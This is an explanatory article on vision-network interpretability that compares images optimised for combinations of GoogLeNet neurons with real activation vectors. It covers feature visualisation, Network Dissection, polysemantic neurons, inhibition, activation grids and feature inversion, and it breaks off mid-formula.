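# How neurons combine in a network's activations: optimised images and real activation vectors compared

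## Neurons, directions and activation vectors

A neural network that recognises images consists of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that on. The first list holds the colours of the picture's pixels, and the last holds one score for every label the network can give. Researchers call the units that compute these numbers neurons, by analogy with the brain. Much of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, began with the question of what kind of picture makes a single neuron produce a high value. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace this question to neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a particular orientation.

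Studying neurons one at a time can miss part of what a layer represents. A photograph of a dog activates many neurons in a layer at once, and the layer may represent the dog through their combination. Researchers can study a combination by synthesising an image that activates it as strongly as possible, or they can feed real photographs through the network and record which combinations occur. The two methods can give quite different impressions of the same pair of neurons, and simple geometry explains why.

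### What a layer computes

A neuron multiplies each value it receives by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. With weights 2 and −1, for instance, the inputs 3 and 1 give an output of 5, while the inputs 1 and 3 give a sum of −1 and so an output of 0. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe every neuron in the network they studied this way, as a linear combination of the previous layer's neurons followed by a ReLU, the step that turns negative values into zero. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance what a neuron in the middle of the network should respond to.

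In a convolutional network, each neuron takes its inputs from a small window of the previous layer, such as three positions by three, and the network applies the same weights to every window across the image. A neuron that responds to floppy ears therefore responds to them in the top left corner as well as in the middle.

The meaning of "neuron" varies between papers. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses "neuron" for the detector at one position and "channel" for the same detector across all positions. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) instead describes one set of neurons that the network runs on each patch of the image. The second usage is more convenient for studying combinations. In it, a neuron is a channel and produces one value for every position.

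### GoogLeNet and ImageNet

Several well-known studies of neuron combinations use the same network, GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in labelling photographs, where it won the classification task (*Going deeper with convolutions*, 2014). Later papers often call it InceptionV1, after its building block, the Inception module. Each module runs filters covering 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 positions alongside a pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, and joins all the outputs into one long list. The network takes images of 224×224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights, most of them inside nine Inception modules. Interpretability researchers label these modules mixed3a to mixed5b and treat each as one layer.

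The layer mixed4c, in the middle of the network, has 512 neurons and a grid of 14×14 positions, so one photograph produces 196 × 512 = 100,352 numbers there. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) represents such an output as a cube, with two axes for position and a third for the neuron. The 512 numbers at one position, one from each neuron, form an activation vector, which describes the patch of the photograph that feeds that position. One photograph therefore gives 196 activation vectors in mixed4c. In the last module, where the grid has shrunk to 7×7, it gives 49 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

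*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) averages a convolutional layer's values over all positions to get one vector per image. This is convenient, but it can make two neurons appear to fire together when they don't do so at any position. For example, if one patch gives (4, 0) on two neurons and another gives (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), even though neither patch activated both neurons.

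The term "activation vector" is easy to confuse with "neuron activation vector". In a table with a row for every patch and a column for every neuron, an activation vector, as used above, is a row. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a "neuron activation vector" as one neuron's values over all the inputs in a dataset, which is a column.

ImageNet, the source of the photographs, is also a name for two datasets. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories in the full collection. Most researchers who speak of training a network on ImageNet mean the subset chosen for the 2012 challenge, which has 1,431,167 images in 1,000 categories. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that 50,000 of these images are for validation,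 100,000 for testing and the rest, well over a million, for training. More than 100 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021), so dogs appear often in research on what GoogLeNet's neurons detect.

The method may also work better on GoogLeNet than on other networks. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed to them "unusually semantically meaningful", though they could not yet explain why.

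### Activation space, directions and scores

Activation space is the space of all possible activation vectors of a layer, with one axis for each neuron. For a layer of two neurons, A and B, it is a plane, and a patch that gives A the value 3 and B the value 1 corresponds to the point (3, 1). The activation space of mixed4c has 512 dimensions. Because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, the vectors GoogLeNet produces all lie in the region where every coordinate is zero or more.

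A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, written as a vector v in the same space and usually scaled to length 1. Neuron A alone is the direction (1, 0). The direction (1, 1)/√2 weights A and B equally, and (1, −1)/√2 rises with A and falls with B. The score of an activation vector h along v is the dot product

h·v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ,

so each neuron's value counts in proportion to its weight in the direction. The point (3, 1) scores 4/√2, or about 2.83, along (1, 1)/√2. The points (2, 2) and (4, 0) score exactly the same. A score is a single number, and it cannot tell an even mixture of two neurons from one neuron firing alone.

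Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave an early reason to study directions other than single neurons in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). From images that a network had not seen in training, they collected those with the highest values on a single neuron and those with the highest scores along a random direction. They did this for a network that reads handwritten digits and for AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet network. In both networks, the images for a random direction seemed to share a theme just as the images for a neuron did, and they concluded that the axes of activation space are not special. Their evidence was a visual comparison of a few rows of pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert later found that random directions in GoogLeNet often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) still treats a network's features as directions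 that need not line up with single neurons, and the superposition hypothesis holds that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by letting those directions overlap.

### Two questions about one direction

Once a direction is fixed, a researcher can ask which input drives the network furthest along it. Write h(x) for the activation vector of an input x. The task is then to find

x* = argmax h(x)·v,

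where x ranges over every possible image, including images that no camera would ever take. Researchers approximate the answer by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step so that the score rises, and the product is an optimised image.

A researcher can also ask which activation vectors real inputs produce. This requires a dataset but no optimisation. The researcher runs the images through the network, records their activation vectors and looks at where they fall in activation space. The result is a cloud of points instead of one picture. The top real examples that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues inspected are an intermediate case. They maximise the same score h·v as an optimised image does, but x ranges only over a set of real photographs.

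The two questions have different answers because real inputs fill so little of the activation space. If each neuron in mixed4c could only be on or off, the layer would have 2⁵¹² possible combinations, a number with 155 digits. A million photographs with 196 positions each give only 196 million vectors. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that recorded activations can therefore show only what the sampled data contains.

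An optimised image avoids that limit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert stress that it also separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph doesn't show whether the neuron is responding to the bird or the branch, whereas optimisation puts into the image only what raises the score. But optimisation usually yields a single extreme case, while a dataset can also show what makes a neuron fire weakly or moderately.

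### What "interact" can mean

In one sense, neurons interact when they jointly represent something that none of them represents alone. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron. It represents cars across several neurons that seem to mainly detect dogs, so reading "car" from that layer requires reading those neurons together.

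Co-firing, by contrast, is statistical. Two neurons co-fire if they tend to be active on the same real inputs. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues observe that many neurons are so closely correlated that it makes sense to treat them as one unit. Co-firing depends on both the network and the dataset, so it may disappear when the photographs change, even if the network's weights stay the same.

Neurons can also interact through their joint effect on later layers. *Zoom In* describes a chain of layers in GoogLeNet that handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two separate pathways. Each pathway inhibits the other, and at the end both feed neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The left-facing and right-facing neurons should therefore seldom fire on the same patch, even though they affect the same later neurons. Optimised images and recorded activation vectors don't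 show this joint effect, since both depend only on the layers up to the one under study, so researchers have to intervene on the network to measure it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) did this by setting growing groups of neurons to zero and tracking how fast the network's accuracy fell.

### Two sets of patches

An invented example shows how much the first two senses can differ. Suppose a researcher runs two sets of 100 patches through a network that has a layer with neurons A and B. In set P, half the patches give (4, 0) and half give (0, 4). In set Q, half give (4, 4) and half give (0, 0).

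| | Set P | Set Q |
|---|---|---|
| Values of A alone | 4 on 50 patches, 0 on 50 | 4 on 50 patches, 0 on 50 |
| Values of B alone | 4 on 50 patches, 0 on 50 | 4 on 50 patches, 0 on 50 |
| Covariance of A and B | −4 | +4 |
| Scores along (1, 1)/√2 | 2.83 on all 100 | 5.66 on 50, 0 on 50 |
| Scores along (1, −1)/√2 | 2.83 on 50, −2.83 on 50 | 0 on all 100 |

In both sets, each neuron has a mean of 2 and fires on half the patches, but the covariance between the two neurons differs. The covariance is the average, over all patches in a set, of the product of the two neurons' deviations from their means. In P, one neuron is above its mean whenever the other is below, so every patch contributes 2 × (−2) = −4. Every patch in Q contributes +4, because the two neurons are always above or below their means together.

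Suppose A detects dog heads that face left and B detects dog heads that face right. P is then what one would expect from photographs of single dogs. All patches in P score 2.83 along (1, 1)/√2, so a list of top real examples would be an arbitrary mixture of left and right. An optimised image might show a head facing each way, reach (4, 4) and score 5.66, which no patch in P does. (The activations could also exceed 4, or fall short of it if the two neurons inhibit each other.) Such an image correctly shows what drives the network along this direction, but it is a misleading guide to P, where the two neurons are never active together. It also could not distinguish P from Q, because the optimisation uses the network and neither set of patches.

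In Q, the weakness is in the real data. If its 50 active patches all show a bird on a branch, both neurons may detect birds, or A may detect birds and B branches. The recorded vectors are (4, 4) in either case, so the top patches can't show which explanation is right. Optimisation can try to activate A without B by targeting the direction (1, −1)/√2, so that an image's score rises with A and falls with B. A bird on a plain background that gives (4, 0) would score 2.83, while every patch in Q scores 0, and would be good evidence that the neurons detect different things.

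Maximising A alone would be a poorer test, because B might rise with it. Nguyen and colleagues report, for example, that an image optimised for the class "hartebeest" is likely to excite the neuron for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike. A failure to separate the neurons is weaker evidence than a success, because the search may have missed an image that separates them. But a success can also be uninformative. Without further constraints, the optimiser may reach (4, 0) with a pattern of fine noise that shows neither bird nor branch, which is why much of the work on optimised images has gone into restricting the search.

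## Optimising one image for several neurons in GoogLeNet

Researchers were synthesising images for single neurons five years before GoogLeNet existed. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues first considered collecting the real inputs that activate a neuron most. But they would then have had to decide how many inputs to keep, work out what those inputs had in common, and find which part of each had produced the high activation. So they searched among all possible inputs instead.

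They started from an image in which every pixel had a random value and calculated the gradient, a list with one number per pixel. Each number gives how fast the neuron's value would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. They changed every pixel in proportion to its number and repeated this until the neuron's value stopped rising. After each step they rescaled the image, so that it couldn't raise the value merely by gaining contrast. Nguyen and colleagues write one step, without the rescaling, as

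xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ,

where a is the neuron's value and ε sets the size of the step. Training a network involves the same kind of calculation, but training changes the weights, while here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained on handwritten digits or 12×12 patches of natural photographs. For each neuron, they started the optimisation from nine random images, and most of these ended in roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a neuron several layers deep could have many unrelated peaks.

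In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert produced such images for every neuron in GoogLeNet. The objective is the number that the optimiser increases. It can be a neuron's value at one position, the sum of its values over all positions, a measure of activity in a whole layer, or the score of a class such as "hartebeest". For classes they preferred the raw score to the probability, because a class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes, and lowering those is often the easiest way to raise it.

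*Feature Visualization* optimises most of its images for the sum of activations over all positions, so they often show the same eye or wheel many times. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that every pixel then has several detectors almost centred on it, so the image fills with copies of whatever the neuron detects. The repetition comes from the objective and doesn't mean that the neuron detects groups of eyes.

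### Restricting the search

In GoogLeNet, plain gradient ascent produces an image that strongly activates the neuron but is full of fine noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an example from CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, where they optimised an image for the class "bell pepper". The network labelled the result a bell pepper, but a person can't recognise anything in it.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network mislabel them. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so that AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich". The average change over 64 images was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If such small changes can change a network's output so much, an optimiser that can alter every pixel will find them too.

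Nobody fully understood why the noise takes this form. Part of the cause seems to be that the network shrinks its grid, by pooling or by moving a filter more than one position at a time. The gradient passes back through these steps unevenly, in a checkerboard pattern, and each update adds some of that pattern to the image.

Researchers had tried to fix this by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image slightly after every step, but both methods also weaken genuine edges. Others trained a second network to generate realistic images and searched only among its outputs. This gives the most photorealistic results, but makes it hard to tell whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator. Choosing among real photographs is the most restrictive option, and it brings back the problem of the bird and the branch.

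Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined two lighter restrictions. At every step they altered the image at random before passing it to GoogLeNet. They padded it by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, and scaled it by one of five factors between 0.95 and 1.05. Then they rotated it by up to 5 degrees either way, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropped the padding. A pattern that activates the neurons strongly only when its pixels are exactly aligned loses its effect under these changes, while an eye or a wheel keeps most of its effect.

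They also described the image to the optimiser as a sum of waves (a Fourier representation) instead of a list of pixels. The waves range from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. They scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy, which slows the growth of the fine ones. They also measured how strongly the red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in the training images, and used these correlations to replace the three colours with mixtures that vary independently.

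With this setup, they ran Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. Adam is an optimisation algorithm that adapts the size of each step to recent gradients.

Describing the image as waves changes which small alteration raises the score fastest, and so which peak the optimiser reaches, though every image keeps the same score. The three researchers couldn't tell whether this only speeds up the search or also restricts it. Their images kept improving with more steps, which suggests that ordinary gradient ascent is just slow. But with every other restriction switched off, the wave representation still seemed to reduce the noise.

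### Adding and interpolating neurons

The same procedure works for a combination of neurons if the objective is a weighted sum of their values instead of one neuron's value. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a neuron that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, and the optimiser produced a black-and-white mosaic. They compare this to arithmetic on word vectors. In the best-known example, which *Toy Models of Superposition* also cites, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

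To see more than the midpoint, they moved gradually from one neuron to the other. For neurons with values a and b, the objective is

(1 − t)·a + t·b,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* includes a series of six images that starts at a neuron for artistic patterns and ends at one for lizard eyes.

Such a series is hard to read when each image is optimised independently from different noise. An eye may appear in the top left of one image and the bottom right of the next, and these differences in layout obscure the differences that come from t. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore added a small alignment term, which rewards similar lower-layer activations in neighbouring images, and let the images share some of their parameters.

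*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes each image in the series as the sum of its own full-resolution part and a part shared by all the images, usually at lower resolution. A final function keeps the pixel values in range. Sharing a part helps align the images, as a simpler case shows. Suppose an optimiser starts two numbers, x and y, at random and adjusts each to minimise (z² − 1)², which is zero at both 1 and −1. They end on opposite sides of zero half the time. If x and y both include a shared amount s, any change in s moves them the same way, so they end on the same side more often. Similarly, the shared part of the images makes the optimiser more likely to put the eyes in the same place, though each image could still take any form.

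Nguyen and colleagues describe similar experiments on the class scores of CaffeNet, using a generator network to keep the images realistic. Optimising for "castle" and "candles" together produced something like a castle on fire, and "piano" with "candles" produced a candle on a piano. They also suggest giving one class a negative weight, such as raising "impala" while lowering "hartebeest", to find out how a network tells the two antelopes apart.

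However, maximising a weighted sum doesn't require both neurons to fire. Suppose the best image for neuron A gives it an average value of 10 over all positions and gives B zero, and the best image for B does the reverse. With equal weights of ½, either image scores 5. An image with A's pattern on the left and B's on the right also scores about 5. A blend that activates both neurons at every position scores higher only if the two neurons' values average more than 5. The optimiser should therefore produce a blend if each neuron can reach 7 in it, but should keep the patterns apart or drop one if each can reach only 4.

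A black-and-white mosaic is some evidence that one pattern can activate both neurons strongly. The image alone doesn't show the neurons' activation values or whether the two ever fire together on a photograph, and the optimiser may have missed a better image. Some later objectives also reward a small angle between the image's activation vector and the chosen direction.

### A neuron for cats, foxes and cars

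Adding neurons is easiest to interpret when each has one meaning, but neuron 55 in mixed4e has more than one. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert synthesised several different images for it, they got cats, foxes and car bodies. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues list cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that cats and cars share some subtle visual property, because the optimised images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

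The next layer can't distinguish a cat from a car using a high value on such a polysemantic neuron alone. It also has to use the other neurons that fire with it. Polysemantic neurons complicate adding neurons together too, since a blend of neuron 55 and a texture neuron might combine the texture with a cat or with a car. They also make the connections between layers harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. They suspect that polysemantic neurons arise from superposition.

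A single optimised image can easily hide this, because it may show only one of the things to which a neuron responds. Starting again from new noise often doesn't help, as the nine starts in the 2009 experiments suggest. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead optimised several images at once and added a diversity term, which rewards them for differing from each other. For each image they first calculated a Gram matrix G, with one entry for every pair of neurons i and j in a layer:

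Gᵢⱼ = Σ hᵢ(p)·hⱼ(p),

where the sum runs over all positions p. The entry is large if the two neurons are strongly active at the same positions, wherever in the image those are. The diversity term is minus the sum, over all pairs of images, of the cosine similarity between their Gram matrices. The optimiser raises this term together with the usual objective.

The Gram matrix thus records which neurons fire together within an image. Suppose an image has two positions, and neurons A and B have values (4, 0) at one and (0, 4) at the other. Its matrix has 16 for A with itself, 16 for B with itself and 0 for A with B. A second image has values (4, 4) and (0, 0), so its matrix has 16 everywhere. Each neuron has the same average value in both images, but the cosine similarity of their matrices is about 0.71, compared with 1 for identical matrices. The diversity term therefore differentiates the two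 images, while an objective based on averages has the same value for both.

The diversity term corrected at least one plausible mistake. The ordinary image for neuron 143 in mixed4a shows eyes under downward curves, which suggests that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron mostly responds to fur. The real images that activated the neuron most were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

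But the diversity term can also introduce features unrelated to the neuron, such as stray eyes, or separate the images in unnatural ways. For example, a neuron in mixed5a responds to many kinds of ball, but the diversity term doesn't neatly put a football in one image and a tennis ball in another. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note that methods which start from groups of real activations can separate such cases more naturally.

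### Random directions and neuron axes

If a single neuron can respond to both cats and cars, other directions in activation space might be just as useful to study. Szegedy and colleagues argued this in 2013, after comparing neurons with other directions by the real images that most strongly activated each.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this comparison by eye with a count. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark which pixels belong to a concept. For each neuron, they set a threshold that its value exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the image regions where the value was above it. They divided the area where these regions overlapped a concept by the total area covered by either or both. If the result exceeded 0.04, they counted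 the neuron as a detector for that concept. If several concepts qualified, they kept the best match. They scored each layer by the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

They applied this to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes. The layer has 256 neurons. They multiplied its activation vectors by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new axis was a mixture of the original neurons, and scored the new axes in the same way. The rotated layer had 80% fewer concept detectors. They also tried smaller rotations, and the number of detectors fell steadily as the rotation increased.

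A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it by multiplying by the transpose of Q. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the extended version of the study, tested whether a network can learn from a rotated layer. Retraining the upper layers of a scene-classifying AlexNet raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it. The extended study also repeated the full rotation ten times on two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. Both lost detectors, and the scene network, which started with more, lost more.

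This version also may help explain why the 2013 comparison came out differently. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated axis looked highly consistent, but the axis matched the concept less well over the whole dataset. The rows of pictures in the 2013 paper showed only a few top images, which can make a direction seem to match a concept better than it does.

The count has its own weaknesses. The 4% overlap threshold is low, and the count misses any direction that responds to a consistent pattern for which Broden has no label. Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels of neurons that had a clear meaning. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37%, compared with 82%. But these faults affect both neurons and rotated axes, and they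 could explain an 80% drop only if they affected the rotated axes far more.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* reports that researchers usually explain the advantage of neurons by the ReLU. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes play a part in the computation that other directions don't. A few unusual directions could still be more interpretable than any neuron, because a random rotation tests only typical directions.

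Szegedy and colleagues and Bau and colleagues judged directions only by real images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also looked at optimised images. They found random directions interpretable, but less often than neurons, a result between those of the other two groups. Their evidence is the least systematic of the three, because they gave no count and picked the published examples by hand for their interpretability.

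### What optimisation adds

The main argument for optimisation is still that it separates causes from correlates. Nguyen and colleagues give an example using a network that writes captions. They synthesised images to make it produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the images showed branches and trees but no birds. The network also correctly captioned a real photograph of a bird on a branch, but its caption still mentioned a bird after they edited the bird out.

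Optimisation can also produce combinations that a dataset lacks. If ImageNet has no photograph of a black-and-white mosaic, a researcher can still synthesise an image of one. Researchers can also start from an existing image and ask how it would have to change for one more neuron to fire.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert admitted that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether especially meaningful ones exist. Trying every combination of neurons isn't practical, because the 512 neurons of mixed4c form 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million triples, even with fixed weights. Interpolation shows how a few directions interact, but hundreds interact at once in a real image. Their pictures also don't show whether an optimised image gives people the right idea of what a neuron does on photographs. Later experiments tested this.

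### Excitation and inhibition in one image

Most of these combinations are used to study what makes neurons fire, and inhibition has received less attention. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) doubt that it is useful to study inhibition by looking for the images that push a neuron furthest below zero. The ReLU sets all negative values to zero, so a strongly inhibited neuron has the same effect on the rest of the network as a mildly inhibited one. In GoogLeNet's later layers, the most inhibiting images also seem to have no clear relation to the most exciting ones. People who were shown a neuron's most exciting images could learn to pick out its most inhibiting image in the first layer but not in later ones.

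Inhibition matters most when something else excites the neuron. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 outputs 0 if both its inputs are 0. It also outputs 0 if its inputs are 3 and 6, because their contributions, 6 and −6, cancel. Hamblin and colleagues call an image maximally tense if, as in the second case, it strongly excites and strongly inhibits a neuron at the same time. Their example is a banana detector that should ignore ducks' bills. If a bill looks enough like a banana to excite the detector, other neurons have to inhibit it.

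To find tense images, they estimated how much each neuron in an earlier layer contributes to a target neuron f. The contribution of a neuron with value hᵢ is

Sᵢ = hᵢ · ∂f/∂hᵢ,

which in the example above is simply the weight times the input. They added up the positive and the negative contributions separately, and an image is tense if both totals are large. The method assumes that all the contributions together roughly equal the target's value. The researchers tested this on 20 class scores in several networks. The two quantities correlated almost perfectly when they started from most of the layers, but not when they started from the pixels.

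The researchers then examined neuron 379 in mixed3b, which detects curves. Some of its tense images had a curve that excites the neuron in one place and a curve that inhibits it in another. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same place, through different neurons in the layer below. A heat map can't separate these, because it highlights the same part of the photograph for both. So for each photograph, they took the positive contributions as one direction and the negative contributions as another, and optimised an image for each. The two images show what excites the neuron and what inhibits it.

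The photograph and the target neuron determine both directions, so choosing them involves less guesswork. The method also gives some evidence of how neurons jointly affect a later one. However, the effect is estimated from gradients, and the researchers didn't switch off the inhibiting neurons to see whether the target would then fire.

Superposition causes a more serious problem. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of six numbers. An exact solution needs 12 neurons in the middle layer, two for each number. In the network with 12, each number contributed only to its own output, but with 10, 8 or 6, numbers also made positive and negative contributions to unrelated outputs, and these largely cancelled out. Such inputs are tense by the definition above, but the tension comes only from the shortage of neurons.

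Hamblin and colleagues found signs of the same thing in GoogLeNet. For 20 random neurons in each layer, they compared the images that activate each neuron most with those that produce the largest contributions of either sign. The most activating images were almost all different from neuron to neuron. The images with the largest contributions overlapped much more, especially in the deeper layers, as expected if features interfere with many neurons at once. Photographs crowded with objects might also produce some of this overlap. They conclude that explaining inhibition clearly in deep layers will probably require first finding a way to separate the overlapping features.

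## Visualising the activations of a single photograph

In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised images for combinations of neurons, but they had no good way to choose which combinations to try. Running a photograph through the network produces a combination of neuron values at every position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published in 2018, uses these combinations as the directions for optimising images.

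### Slices of the activation cube

A layer's activation cube has three natural kinds of slice. A cell is one neuron's value at one position. A column is the activation vector at one position. A sheet contains one neuron's values at all positions, and laying it over the photograph gives a heat map.

A heat map for a neuron that detects floppy ears shows where the photograph has such ears, but not what else the network detected there. A column contains everything the layer computed for one patch, but nothing about the patches around it. The individual cells together contain all the information, but there are far too many to inspect one by one. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues think even a layer's few hundred heat maps can overwhelm a person.

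### Semantic dictionaries

An activation vector is a list of unlabelled numbers. A semantic dictionary puts an optimised image, or icon, next to each neuron's value and sorts the neurons from strongest to weakest activation. For an image patch from a dog's head, the first icons might show a floppy ear, a snout and fur.

The researchers' software library, Lucid, includes an interactive version for GoogLeNet. As the user moves the pointer over a photograph, the program displays the four neurons with the highest values at that position, each with its icon and a bar showing its value. The icons don't depend on the photograph, so the researchers optimised one for every neuron in advance, which takes a few hours on a graphics processor.

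Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues prefer icons to words because a word can hide differences between neurons. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different amounts of droop, ear lengths and surroundings. A neuron might also detect something familiar that has no short name, like the column of light where the sun hits rippling water.

The dictionary shows which neurons fired and how strongly, but the user still has to work out what they represent together. A fixed icon can also mislead. If the icon for neuron 55 in mixed4e shows a cat, the dictionary will display a cat even when the neuron is responding to the front of a car. Four entries may also leave out most of a vector. If four neurons have the value 10 and another hundred have the value 3, the weaker neurons account for 900 of the vector's squared length of 1,300, but none of them appears.

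### Activation grids

An activation grid has one picture for each position, optimised in the direction of the whole activation vector there. The pictures are arranged in the same way as their patches in the photograph, so the grid is a rough map of what the layer detected in each part of the image. In GoogLeNet, grids for early layers show edges, and grids for later layers show more complex shapes and parts of objects.

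The grid combines the two methods by taking combinations of neurons that occur in a photograph and optimising a picture of each. In set P from the earlier example, the detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads never fire together. A grid for one of those photographs could have pictures for (4, 0) and (0, 4), but none for (4, 4), which a researcher choosing directions by hand might well have tried. The details of each picture still come from the optimiser, so whiskers in a cell mean that whiskers raise the score, but the photograph may have none at that position.

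Using the whole vector also makes polysemantic neurons less of a problem. If neuron 55 fires together with several fur detectors, an image of a cat should score higher than an image of a car.

Lucid's *Activation Grids*, the code for this method, uses a photograph of a dog and a cat. The layer mixed4d produces 196 activation vectors for the photograph, and the program optimises a picture 48 pixels wide for each. When it optimises them independently, neighbouring pictures may not fit together. One dog snout may face left and the next right, because the same vector can correspond to either. A second version therefore lets the pictures for similar vectors share some of their parameters. Some of the continuity between pictures then comes from the shared parameters, so it is weak evidence that the network detected one continuous dog.

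### Feature inversion

Researchers had worked backwards from activations to images before. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded a layer's entire output for a photograph and searched for another image with nearly the same output. They started from random noise and minimised

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x),

where Φ(x) is the layer's output for the image x and Φ₀ is the recorded output. R(x) is a penalty on unnatural pixel patterns, and λ sets its weight. With a much smaller penalty, they matched the recorded output very accurately with images that barely looked like photographs.

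They tested this on a close copy of AlexNet, using 100 photographs that were not in its training data. The error was the distance between the outputs for the original and the reconstruction, divided by the average distance between the outputs for two different photographs. It rarely exceeded 20% and averaged 8.5% in the last layer.

Two images can look different even when the error is low. Inverting the convolutional layers gave recognisable copies of the photograph that became fuzzier with depth. The layers after them gave arrangements of similar parts. For example, a photograph of a flamingo produced several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and scales. These images produced nearly the same activations as the original. Inversion is therefore useful for finding out what information a network keeps and what it discards, as *Feature Visualization* points out.

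Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct an image from the first network's activations. They could recover colours and rough contours from the higher layers, and even from the class probabilities.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted parts of a layer. When they used only the central 5×5 positions, they recovered part of the picture, sometimes a smaller part than those positions could in principle respond to. Their network has two sets of neurons that stay separate through the first several layers. Reconstructions from one set showed mainly broad areas of colour, and those from the other showed mainly fine differences in brightness. These reconstructions are direct evidence of what a group of neurons represents jointly, though the network's design had already defined the groups.

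*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* also uses the term feature inversion for pictures of single activation vectors, but it maximises the dot product with the recorded vector, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi try to match the vector. If the recorded vector is (4, 4), the best possible image under their objective gives exactly (4, 4). The dot product with (4, 4) is 32 for that image but 64 for one that gives (8, 8), so maximising it exaggerates the activations. The resulting picture is more like a caricature of the patch than a reconstruction.

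### Dot product, cosine and length

Maximising the dot product, like maximising any weighted sum, can also leave a neuron inactive. Suppose the target is v = (1, 1), left unscaled for simplicity, and the optimiser can reach either h = (9, 0) or h = (4, 4).

| Objective | h = (9, 0) | h = (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 9 | 8 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 1 |
| Angle-weighted, n = 1 | 6.4 | 8 |
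| Angle-weighted, n = 4 | 2.25 | 8 |

The dot product is higher for (9, 0) than for (4, 4), even though only one of the two neurons fires in (9, 0). Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them, and it is higher for (4, 4). But it also gives (0.01, 0.01) a perfect score of 1, so an optimiser that uses it alone may produce an image that hardly activates either neuron.

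Carter and colleagues combined the two by multiplying the dot product by the cosine similarity n times:

(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|h||v|)ⁿ.

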